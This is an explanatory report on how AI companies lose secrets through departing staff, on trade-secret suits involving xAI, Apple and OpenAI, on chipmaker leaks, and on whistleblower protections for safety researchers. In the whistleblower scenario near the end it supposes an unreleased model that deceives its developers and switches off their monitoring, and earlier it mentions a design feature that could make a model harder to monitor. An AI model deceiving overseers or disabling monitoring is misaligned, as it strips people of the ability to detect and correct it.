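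Mint reported that AI employees frequently move between companies, which creates another way for information to leak. Lawsuits provide the most detailed public accounts of how this happens, but they consist mostly of one company's claims about another. No trial has yet tested the claims described here against OpenAI, Apple or the AI engineers involved.

### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on 28 August 2025. Li had joined in early 2024 and had broad access because he was one of roughly 20 early engineers on the Grok chatbot, according to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025).

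xAI alleges that Li copied confidential documents from his work laptop to at least one personal system on 25 July, the day about $7 million from his xAI shares became available to him. He resigned three days later. By then he had allegedly accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on 19 August. xAI says he renamed and compressed the files before uploading them and deleted his browser history and system logs. After resigning, he signed a statement that he had returned the company's property and deleted any copies, which xAI says was false.

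xAI sued 34 days after the alleged copying, so it took at most that long to discover it. The detail in its claims suggests that some records survived the deletions. xAI also says that Li admitted taking the material, both orally and in a handwritten document. Li has denied wrongdoing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*.

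In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that eight former employees had taken Grok's source code and other confidential information when they moved there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed this case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*.

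xAI's revised version relied heavily on Li, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June 2026, Lin dismissed the case permanently. She ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that he revealed any in the presentation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. She also held that asking a candidate about his previous work is not the same as inducing him to disclose trade secrets.

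The ruling left open whether anyone took anything. When a defendant asks for dismissal this early, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would be enough to win. Lin found too little to connect OpenAI with whatever the former employees had done. Her ruling did not decide the claims against Li himself, which are in a separate case.

A company that has lost secrets will find this standard hard to meet. It can check its own logs for signs of copying, but evidence that a rival used the files is on the rival's computers, which the company usually cannot search until its case has survived a motion to dismiss. Under a lower standard, though, any company could force a competitor into an expensive search whenever an engineer changed jobs.

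### Apple's claims against OpenAI

In a complaint dated 10 July 2026, Apple (2026) accused OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees of stealing trade secrets. The case concerns consumer devices, but the alleged methods would work equally well for stealing AI research.

One of them, an electrical engineer named Chang Liu, left Apple for OpenAI on 22 January 2026 after eight years. Apple alleges that he ignored its requests for an exit interview and kept a work laptop. Around 9 February, he discovered that a fault in Apple's login system still let him into its network storage. "LOL," he wrote to Alyssa Peng, a friend who still worked at Apple. Over the next several weeks, he allegedly downloaded dozens of files, including a presentation on testing circuit boards and a compilation of more than a thousand pages.

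Apple found much of its evidence in messages left on its own laptops, and it was lucky that Liu and Peng had discussed the downloads there. It sued 151 days after 9 February, so it took no more than five months to find them. According to Apple, Liu later told Peng to switch to LINE, a private messaging app, and advised her how to copy files without "trouble with the security team". Peng joined OpenAI in April.

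The other former employee, Tang Tan, was a vice president at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple alleges that he used its secret project names to question job candidates about unreleased products, and asked them to bring parts for "show and tell". An interviewer who knows those names can ask candidates what they remember about specific projects. In August, Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

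OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple is trying to discourage employees from leaving by treating ordinary job interviews as theft. According to Freedom Bunker's *Judge "Highly Likely" To Grant Apple Injunction As OpenAI Fires Back* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, OpenAI explains Liu's access by saying that Apple employees had asked him to help them find material for their own work and that Apple had failed to close old accounts properly. OpenAI also says that Tan had told his team not to use other companies' confidential information.

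Apple's forensic expert concluded that Liu used a file containing trade secrets in March 2026, but OpenAI's disputed that there was evidence of such use, according to Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026). If Apple's expert is right, the case involves the use of trade secrets and not only their possession, an important difference from xAI's complaint. Apple also makes direct claims about the conduct of OpenAI's managers, which Lin found missing in xAI's case.

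On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some evidence early, including interview guides, copies of devices and the LINE messages between Liu and Peng. TuttoTech's *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026) reported that he was concerned evidence might otherwise disappear. But he refused to give Apple early access to OpenAI's research on metal finishes, batteries and power management.

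At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to order OpenAI not to use the alleged secrets. OpenAI then agreed not to use them while the case continues and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices as evidence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Davila can enforce this agreement, but it does not establish that OpenAI stole anything. The parties are planning for a trial in 2027.

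### Files that allegedly went back to Apple

Hours before the hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation against one of its own former employees, who had come from Apple and returned there after six months at OpenAI. OpenAI alleges that he sent more than 100 confidential files about at least one unreleased device to his personal accounts, some just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June 2026, his last day. The files allegedly included pictures of the device, manufacturing data and supplier information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026).

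OpenAI also says it understands that he presented its product plans to senior Apple leaders. Apple replied that it had started looking on 9 October, the day OpenAI raised the matter, and had found no confidential OpenAI information by 12 October. It asked for more detail so that it could search again. Three days is a short time to search a company as large as Apple, but OpenAI has not yet proved that the presentation took place or contained its secrets.

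OpenAI found the alleged transfers through a forensic investigation prompted by Apple's lawsuit, and told Apple about them 129 days after the employee's last day. Sending files to a personal account on the last day of work is one of the easiest kinds of theft to check for. If the allegation is true, either OpenAI did not check his transfers when he left or its check missed them.

### What the law protects after access ends

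Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't easily find it out by proper means. Anadolu Agency's *Could Apple’s lawsuit become OpenAI’s biggest legal threat?* points out that to win, Apple has to identify particular secrets and show that someone wrongly acquired, disclosed or used them. Showing that OpenAI hired Apple's employees, more than 400 of whom now work there, is not enough.

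Because a company must take reasonable measures to protect its secrets, an access control that fails to stop a thief can still help in court by showing that the company treated the information as secret. Apple's list of measures includes confidentiality agreements, annual training, code names, badges that open only certain buildings, and rules for tracking scrapped parts. Loose access can weaken a case, which is why Ding's lawyers emphasised how many people at Google could open the documents he copied. The measures need not be perfect, so the fault in Apple's login system doesn't automatically end the company's legal protection.

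A secret doesn't lose this protection because someone memorised it. Apple claims even the results of failed experiments as trade secrets, and engineers would often remember those. But the law also lets people use their general skill and experience in a new job, and it is hard to separate that from the secrets they know. An engineer who tells her new colleagues that a certain battery coating cracks may be revealing a secret. If she only steers them towards a different coating, she may give them most of the benefit without mentioning the experiment, and it would be very hard to prove where her preference came from.

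A company can ask for an injunction, a court order that requires someone to do something or stop doing it. It has to act quickly because an injunction can stop a rival from using a secret but can't undo its public disclosure. The company also has to describe precisely what it wants to protect, which is easier for a file than for an employee's twenty years of experience. In October, Davila postponed a decision on material that Apple called "Apple Originated Information" because he found the definition too amorphous.

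An injunction under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act cannot forbid someone to take a job. It can set conditions on the job, but only on evidence that the person threatens to misuse trade secrets, not merely because of what they know.

A non-compete agreement would deal with memory more directly. The employee promises not to work for a competitor for a period, during which her knowledge becomes outdated. California refuses to enforce almost all such agreements with employees, and OpenAI, xAI's former engineer Li and most of the other people in these cases are based there. Since 2024, the state has treated the agreements as void even if the employee signed in another state. California courts also reject the argument, which some other American courts accept, that a person may have to stay out of a new job because she would inevitably use her old employer's secrets there.

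This makes it much harder to prevent leaks of what employees remember, but the rule also has advantages. Employees can leave a bad employer or start a company without spending a year out of work, and good ideas spread faster. AI companies also benefit when they hire from each other, but the company with the most valuable secrets probably loses more than it gains, because it has less to learn from people who worked at its rivals.

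### What a company can do when someone resigns

When an employee gives notice, a company can search its logs for recent downloads, large transfers and messages to personal accounts. Departing employees are more likely than other staff to have taken files, so a smaller share of the alarms will be false than in a search of the whole workforce. If xAI's allegations are true, a search of Li's last week at work would have covered the day he copied the files.

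A search of a departing employee's logs can miss earlier copying. Ding's main series of uploads ended almost eight months before he resigned from Google, so a review of his last 90 days would have missed it. A review of the full year would have revealed part of it. A search on the day someone gives notice also can't be complete, because the employee may take more files afterwards, as OpenAI's former employee allegedly did on his last day.

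Cutting a departing employee's access immediately avoids that problem. Gurman (2026) reported in *OpenAI engineer's 'LOL' moment set stage for legal fight with Apple* that Apple let Tan stay until February 2024 after he announced his departure in late 2023. When its smart glasses chief, Paul Meade, left for OpenAI in June 2026, Apple removed him quickly. The change is understandable, but it prevents an orderly handover and gives employees a reason to hide their plans.

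Employees can also lie about where they are going. In an earlier lawsuit, Apple (2025) alleged that an engineer, Di Liu, said he was leaving to spend time with his family and look after his health, so Apple let him keep his access for two more weeks. Apple says a later review of his laptop showed that he had been negotiating with Snap, which makes augmented-reality glasses, for weeks before he resigned. A company could avoid this by applying the same rules to every resignation in a sensitive team, whatever the reason given.

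Closing a former employee's account works only if it removes every means of access. Chang Liu allegedly kept his access to Apple's network after he left because of a fault that Apple didn't know about. A simple program can detect such faults by comparing each day's successful logins with the list of people who have left. Hardly anyone on that list has a legitimate reason to log in, so nearly every match would be worth investigating, whereas most alarms about current staff are false.

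The company should also collect laptops, phones and badges, and remotely lock any device that an employee fails to return. A lock may not reach a laptop that stays offline, and it does not prevent someone from using a colleague's machine. Apple alleges that Liu used Peng's work laptop while she was still employed there. Such use would appear in the logs as an authorised employee using an authorised device.

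In an exit interview, the company can ask about files and remind the employee of her duties. This may prompt an honest employee to remember and delete an old folder in a private account, but a dishonest one can refuse to come or lie, as xAI says Li did in writing. Apple alleges that OpenAI gave recruits an internal Apple document describing Apple's departure checks and asked them to report any request to sign something. A company should therefore assume that people who plan to steal already know its procedure, and rely more on checks that don't need their cooperation.

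A paid notice period, or garden leave, keeps the employee on the payroll but away from the company's systems and its competitors. It is common in finance and in Britain. If a training method stays valuable for nine months, three months of leave protects it for a third of that time. For an engineer who earns $1 million a year, that leave costs $250,000. A California employer can offer garden leave but will struggle to hold an employee who resigns and gives up the pay. The leave also doesn't stop employees from talking to friends at their old company or the new one.

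The company that hires her can also reduce the risk. It can bar new employees from connecting old devices or accounts, keep them off closely competing projects for a few months, and tell interviewers not to ask about unreleased work. In its analysis of the Apple case, the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler discusses the need for strict controls to avoid "trade secret cross contamination". Hiring companies have an incentive to take these steps because they might otherwise have to let a rival's lawyers search their research. But the company may also want what the new employee knows, so a written policy alone is weak evidence that it took care.

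### Leaks at TSMC and Samsung

Chipmakers have been losing secrets through former employees for decades. Many of their secrets are the same kinds that AI companies have: long technical documents, small tricks that took years to find, and knowledge of what failed.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips. Details of its 2-nanometre manufacturing process, its most advanced at the time, recently leaked. Chen Li-ming, an engineer, had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of chipmaking machines. From August 2023, he asked former colleagues to open confidential files on their work laptops and photographed the screens, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026).

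Another TSMC engineer, who had no permission to use the relevant database, logged in with the account and password of a colleague who knew nothing of the plan. He photographed files between May 2024 and June 2025 and sent the pictures to Chen. In August 2025, about two years after Chen's first requests, TSMC announced that routine monitoring had detected unauthorised activity.

In April 2026, a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to 10 years in prison and three people who worked at TSMC at the time of the theft to between two and six years. Judge Chang Ming-huang said Chen mainly wanted to improve his performance at work (Chan, 2026, *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*). He had been trying to help his new employer win more business from TSMC. The court also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$50 million and ordered it to pay TSMC NT$100 million (about $3.2 million). Tokyo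 Electron said that neither the court nor its own investigation had found that the company organised the theft.

On 30 July, Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen and the engineer who had borrowed the account, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). Their sentences are much longer than Ding's one-year prison sentence in the United States. They were also the first under a 2022 revision of Taiwan's security law that protects core technologies, according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Worker at Tokyo Electron Taiwan Unit Guilty of Info Theft*.

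The damage to TSMC was probably limited. AFP's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026) reported TSMC's statement that the subsidiary was not a competitor and that Chen had not passed the secrets to anyone else. TSMC has an interest in reassuring its customers, but its first claim is clearly right, since Tokyo Electron makes equipment and doesn't manufacture chips for others. The same photographs could have been much more useful to a rival chipmaker.

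In another case, Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager in July 2026 with copying 21 confidential documents, according to *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026). The prosecutors think the copying was intended to benefit a Chinese company. The case came out of an investigation into an alleged espionage network with links to the Chinese military.

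South Korean prosecutors say Samsung's memory technology reached a direct competitor, the Chinese memory maker CXMT. A former Samsung manager, surnamed Kim, joined CXMT in 2016, when the company was new. Prosecutors arrested him in December 2023 and accused him of giving CXMT Samsung's process for making 18-nanometre DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. In February 2025, a Seoul trial court sentenced him to seven years in prison. His arrest came about seven years after his move, long enough for CXMT to build factories and start selling DRAM.

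In December 2025, prosecutors charged more former Samsung employees, alleging that one researcher had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before moving to CXMT. Data-loss prevention software and searches for unusual downloads cannot detect copying by hand. Handwriting is slow, but the temperatures, times and materials for several hundred steps fit in a notebook.

### Why TSMC stayed ahead

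TSMC has kept a large lead over some companies that hired its employees. In 2003, it sued SMIC, a young Chinese chipmaker, accusing it of hiring more than 100 TSMC employees and asking some of them to bring secrets. SMIC agreed in 2005 to pay $175 million. After a California jury found against it in a second case in 2009, SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC some of its shares. TSMC's former staff had brought SMIC years of experience, but two decades after the first lawsuit, SMIC was still generations behind TSMC in manufacturing.

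Part of the explanation is unwritten skill. Making a modern chip takes more than a thousand steps, and a factory can follow the recipe correctly and still produce mostly defective chips. Engineers learn to recognise the causes of defects by working on particular machines for years. TSMC had all its own documents in Arizona, but it still delayed opening its first factory there from 2024 to 2025 because it lacked enough skilled workers to install the equipment. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help.

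Unwritten skill protects a company well against file theft, but less well against competitors hiring its staff. One engineer can explain what a document leaves out, and a whole team can bring most of the skill its members used together. Recruiting a team is therefore a bigger threat than one person copying a folder, even though the copying is easier to sue over.

Making the most advanced chips also requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print tiny patterns with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and export restrictions have prevented SMIC from buying them. Even with a perfect copy of TSMC's process, SMIC would lack the machines to carry it out. The restrictions make SMIC a poor test of how well secrecy works, because it might have caught up by now if it could buy the same equipment.

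Samsung, which could buy such equipment, came much closer. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, left in 2009, taught in South Korea and joined Samsung in 2011 after his non-compete agreement with TSMC had expired. TSMC sued him, and in August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. The order came too late to matter much, because Samsung was already making 14-nanometre chips, including some of Apple's iPhone processors. It is unclear how much Liang contributed to this success, since Samsung had thousands of other engineers and large research budgets.

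TSMC recovered by improving its own process. It made all of Apple's processors for the next iPhone and stayed ahead in later generations. A leak gives a rival the leader's knowledge as it was when the employee left, and the leader keeps working while the rival learns to use it. If the information is *a* months old and the rival needs *d* months to put it into production, the rival is about *a* + *d* months behind even after a perfect leak. For a chip process that is six months old and takes two years to introduce, the gap is about 30 months.

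These cases may make leaks look less harmful than they are. TSMC is famous because it succeeded, while companies that lost their lead after a leak get less attention, and some may never have learned why a rival caught up. CXMT is a more worrying example because it had become the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker by 2025, although government support, a large home market and its own engineers also contributed to its growth.

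### How much of this protects AI companies

Unwritten skills give AI companies some protection. Large training runs fail in ways that manuals don't cover, and researchers learn to judge which experiments are worth the computing time. But an AI company's code already handles much of the kind of work that a chip engineer has to do by hand. A rival that obtained a training program could run parts of it after adapting them to its own systems, while a chipmaker that obtained a manufacturing recipe would still need to adjust hundreds of machines. AI coding assistants make adapting the code easier, and if the rival also hires someone who helped write the program, that person can explain the difficult parts.

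AI's closest equivalent to ASML's machines is the computing power needed to train large models. American export controls on AI chips may therefore slow Chinese companies that have a stolen training method. Computing power gives OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI almost no protection from one another, because they all have enormous data centres. Employees can also move most easily among these companies.

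Constant improvement carries over best because AI advances faster than chipmaking, but a rival can also use what it learns sooner. In an invented example, an engineer joins a competitor knowing a month-old training method, and the competitor needs three months to use it in a new model. The competitor is then only four months behind, compared with 30 in the chip example. If its own research is nearly as good, it can combine the method with ideas that the first company doesn't have and overtake that company.

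A leading AI company can respond by putting discoveries into products sooner, so that it gets more of the benefit before anyone leaves. It can also try harder to keep the few people who understand how its methods fit together. Good pay helps, although Li allegedly copied files on the day he could collect about $7 million, and OpenAI offered Apple's engineers higher pay than Apple did. Interesting work and trust in the company's leaders may keep some people who would leave despite a higher salary, and they also give employees fewer reasons to take anything with them.

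## Employees who disclose on principle

Some employees disclose confidential information because they think outsiders should have it, rather than for payment or a new job. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people for mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. All three deny wrongdoing, and no court has considered the dispute.

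### Three safety researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on teams that studied AI safety, and said they had mishandled sensitive information. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said its investigation had uncovered a pattern of misconduct, but it did not specify what the information was or how they had allegedly mishandled it.

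The Journal later published a fuller account, which Hindustan Times ran in India as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September, OpenAI's security team suspected the three of leaking the internal designs of its models and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had turned on disappearing messages in the chat app Signal. A week later, OpenAI called them to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

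The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the leak under investigation concerned "opaque recurrence", a feature of OpenAI's Astra model that could make its handling of requests harder to monitor. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, identified the person the three researchers were messaging as Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research. OpenAI had allowed Redwood and METR, another non-profit that assesses AI risks, to examine its records of the Hugging Face attack.

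Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Someone passing on secrets would probably use them, but so would many people who want their chats to stay private. An investigator who finds them knows that a conversation took place but not what anyone said. OpenAI may have better evidence that it has not published.

The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI told Korbak, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quoted his reply that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3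 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. If that is right, OpenAI left an old permission in place and then fired her for using it. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the letter says Wang accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and reported the click to an executive. It also denies that any of the three was the source of a press article about OpenAI's new designs, and says they discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

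OpenAI told NPR, KJZZ's source, that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns. METR declined to comment. The public still doesn't know which documents or facts OpenAI thinks left the company, who received them, or how long the company took to notice.

Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three safety researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to fire them. The researchers had asked only that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

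Clear rules would help, but they wouldn't remove the underlying conflict, because a model's design can be both one of a company's most valuable secrets and the thing that makes the model dangerous. Outsiders may need to know how the design works to tell whether people can still monitor the model's reasoning. When Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's in October 2026, it told its own employees to share information with them but excluded model architectures because of the high risk of leaks, according to Hindustan Times. That rule is clear and protects the secret, but it could keep METR from learning about a risk like the one that worried Korbak and his colleagues.

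### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024 with Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher who had warned board members about Chinese infiltration. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cited a report that OpenAI had fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security. He said he had checked it for sensitive material before sending it to three outside researchers for comments. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI allegedly pointed to a line about planning for AGI (AI that matches people at most work) by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him it had fired him, rather than warning him, because of his security memo. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised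 had not led to his departure.

thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, cautioned that Aschenbrenner's account is only one side and may leave things out. But he does at least say what he sent and what OpenAI objected to. The public record of the 2026 dismissals contains no comparable detail.

Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed or checked for sensitive details before sharing a document. This is risky for an employee to do alone, because he may not know which details a rival would find useful. The company can also be wrong, since it has little to lose by labeling too much information confidential. A reviewer who checked documents within a day or two of an employee's request would prevent some disputes over what is confidential, provided employees trusted the reviewer not to block embarrassing material.

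### Why this insider is hard to stop

Safety researchers need much of the access that a leaker would use. They must know a new design to check whether it is safe, and they must read the logs to investigate an accident. OpenAI could have kept Korbak away from the Hugging Face records only by giving the investigation to someone else, who would then have had the same access.

The motive may also appear years after the company hires someone. An employee may join because she trusts the company, then change her mind after a bad test result or a decision to release a model early. A background check looks for debts, crimes and false qualifications, and she may have none. Edward Snowden, who leaked American intelligence documents in 2013, had passed the government's checks.

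Employers have less financial leverage over employees who disclose on principle than over most others. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 to keep his freedom to criticise the company. A company therefore can't count on unvested shares to keep every employee loyal.

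Public criticism is not a useful warning sign either. All three researchers had criticised AI companies or warned about AI under their own names, and The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes Korbak as "very happy" that he was allowed to. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition for slower AI development, perhaps 8 to 10 per cent of the staff of leading AI companies. An employer that investigated every signatory would get almost nothing but false alarms and might give some honest people a reason to leak.

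An employee who discloses on principle may also need to take very little. One page showing that managers knew about a failed test could matter more to a regulator than a thousand pages of code. Restricting access to that page reduces the risk, but the people who still have access often have the most reason to be alarmed by it.

### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI, and left in April 2024. At the time, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. After press coverage in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's equity and released former employees from the promise.

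In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws, which cover illegal conduct, did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

The demands in the letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted, were more modest than the letter's title suggests. The signatories wanted companies to stop punishing criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once such a process existed, should use it first. They claimed a right to go public only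 if no adequate process existed or the process had failed.

The following month, news emerged that anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reported that five lawmakers then asked chief executive Sam Altman whether employee agreements had discouraged reports to regulators. Such agreements can discourage employees from reporting even if a court would refuse to enforce them, because few employees want to pay a lawyer to find out whether they are enforceable.

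### What the law protects

The Defend Trade Secrets Act makes people immune from federal and state trade-secret claims if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees. If they don't, they can't recover extra damages or legal fees when they sue an employee under the Act. The immunity does not excuse breaking into a system to get the evidence. It also covers only trade-secret claims, so the company could still fire the employee.

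California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of leading AI developers from retaliation if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Among other criteria, such a risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

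If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This matters because employers nearly always give another reason. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

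SB 53 does not protect contractors or most employees outside safety work. A more general California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority to deal with it. An engineer on a product team therefore has some protection if she reports a suspected violation, but much less if she reports a danger that is legal.

In the European Union, the 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Workers can report to their employer or go straight to the authorities. The directive also protects people who go public if they have already reported to an authority and it did not take appropriate action in time, normally three months. People can also go public without reporting first if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that an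 official report would lead to retaliation or have little chance of success.

The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and contractors who report violations, serious dangers, or security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, so it would probably cover a warning like Aschenbrenner's. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, workers would be protected when reporting to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay.

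Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's sponsor, tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). No committee had yet debated and amended the House version by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Both versions will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but it is unclear what form their work on AI will take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

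### One safety failure and three people to tell

Suppose a safety researcher at a large AI company in San Francisco finds a log showing that an unreleased model deceived its developers and switched off their monitoring during ordinary work. California's SB 53 requires the company to report such an incident to the state within 15 days if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Two months later, the researcher learns that the company has reported nothing.

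| Whom she tells | US trade-secret immunity | SB 53 | EU rules, for a colleague in Europe | Proposed federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator | Yes, if in confidence and only to report a suspected violation | Yes, for the attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, if the failure breaches the AI Act | Yes, for Congress or the Justice Department |
| A safety group | Not directly | No | Only if the conditions for going public apply | No |
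| A journalist | No | No | Only if the conditions for going public apply | No |

If an employee has a log showing that her company missed a deadline, her safest choice is to send it in confidence to the California attorney general, preferably after seeing a lawyer. She may show the lawyer the log too. She should take only what proves the failure, because if she also downloaded the model's source code, she would find it hard to argue that she did so solely to report a missed deadline.

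A safety group might understand the log much better than the attorney general's staff, but she would have far less protection if she gave it to the group. The company could dismiss her and might sue. The immunity covers disclosures made "indirectly" to an official, so she could argue that the group was only passing the log on, but she would be taking a considerable risk. If the company had hired the group as an auditor, her position would depend on the contract and her instructions, which are among the points in dispute in Korbak's case.

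Going to a journalist could be the fastest way to warn the public. The newspaper would usually be free to publish, but that wouldn't protect the source's job. European rules might protect a researcher in Paris who went to the press after an authority had failed to act, or sooner if the danger was imminent. Her colleague in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on those rules to keep her job.

An employee has less legal protection if the incident she discloses fell just below the threshold for reporting. She would have no violation to report, so the trade-secret immunity would probably not apply. SB 53 would still protect a report to the attorney general if she reasonably believed there was a specific and substantial danger on the scale the law requires. Many worrying test results fall well short of that scale, and the Right to Warn signatories complained about these cases.

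### Trust and secrecy in safety work

OpenAI argues that its safety teams see internal insights that require deep trust, and that people cannot work together without it. The concern is reasonable, because researchers will write down less and invite fewer people to meetings if they think a colleague will pass their unfinished results to outsiders. A company may also respond to a leak by giving its safety staff less access, which makes the next problem harder to find.

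Some disclosures contain dangerous information. The log in the example might show how the model disabled its monitoring, and a report about biological weapons might contain the answers that alarmed its authors. An employee can often disclose a failure without explaining how it happened, but she may misjudge which details are harmless. Confidential reports to officials reduce this danger, which is a good reason for the law to favour them over publication.

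An AI company decides what counts as sensitive, and it has an interest in hiding failures that could delay a product or attract regulation. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's three firings expose the risks of self-policing. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three, its refusal to explain them probably discourages employees who have done nothing wrong from speaking up. Wang said she was worried that staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on. OpenAI may have legal reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, but it could still publish its rules for talking to outside safety groups.

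### Do internal channels prevent leaks?

People who trust an internal channel should have less reason to take their concerns outside the company, but the evidence for this is limited. The SEC has said most of the insiders it rewarded for reporting fraud had first raised their concerns at work or believed that managers already knew. This suggests many whistleblowers would accept an internal solution. The SEC's statement doesn't show how many leaks internal channels prevented, because people whose employers fixed the problem had no reason to contact the SEC.

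Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in 2020 that American companies whose staff made more use of internal reporting systems later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. This may be because better-run companies have both more internal reports and fewer lawsuits. The study did not measure leaks to journalists or safety groups.

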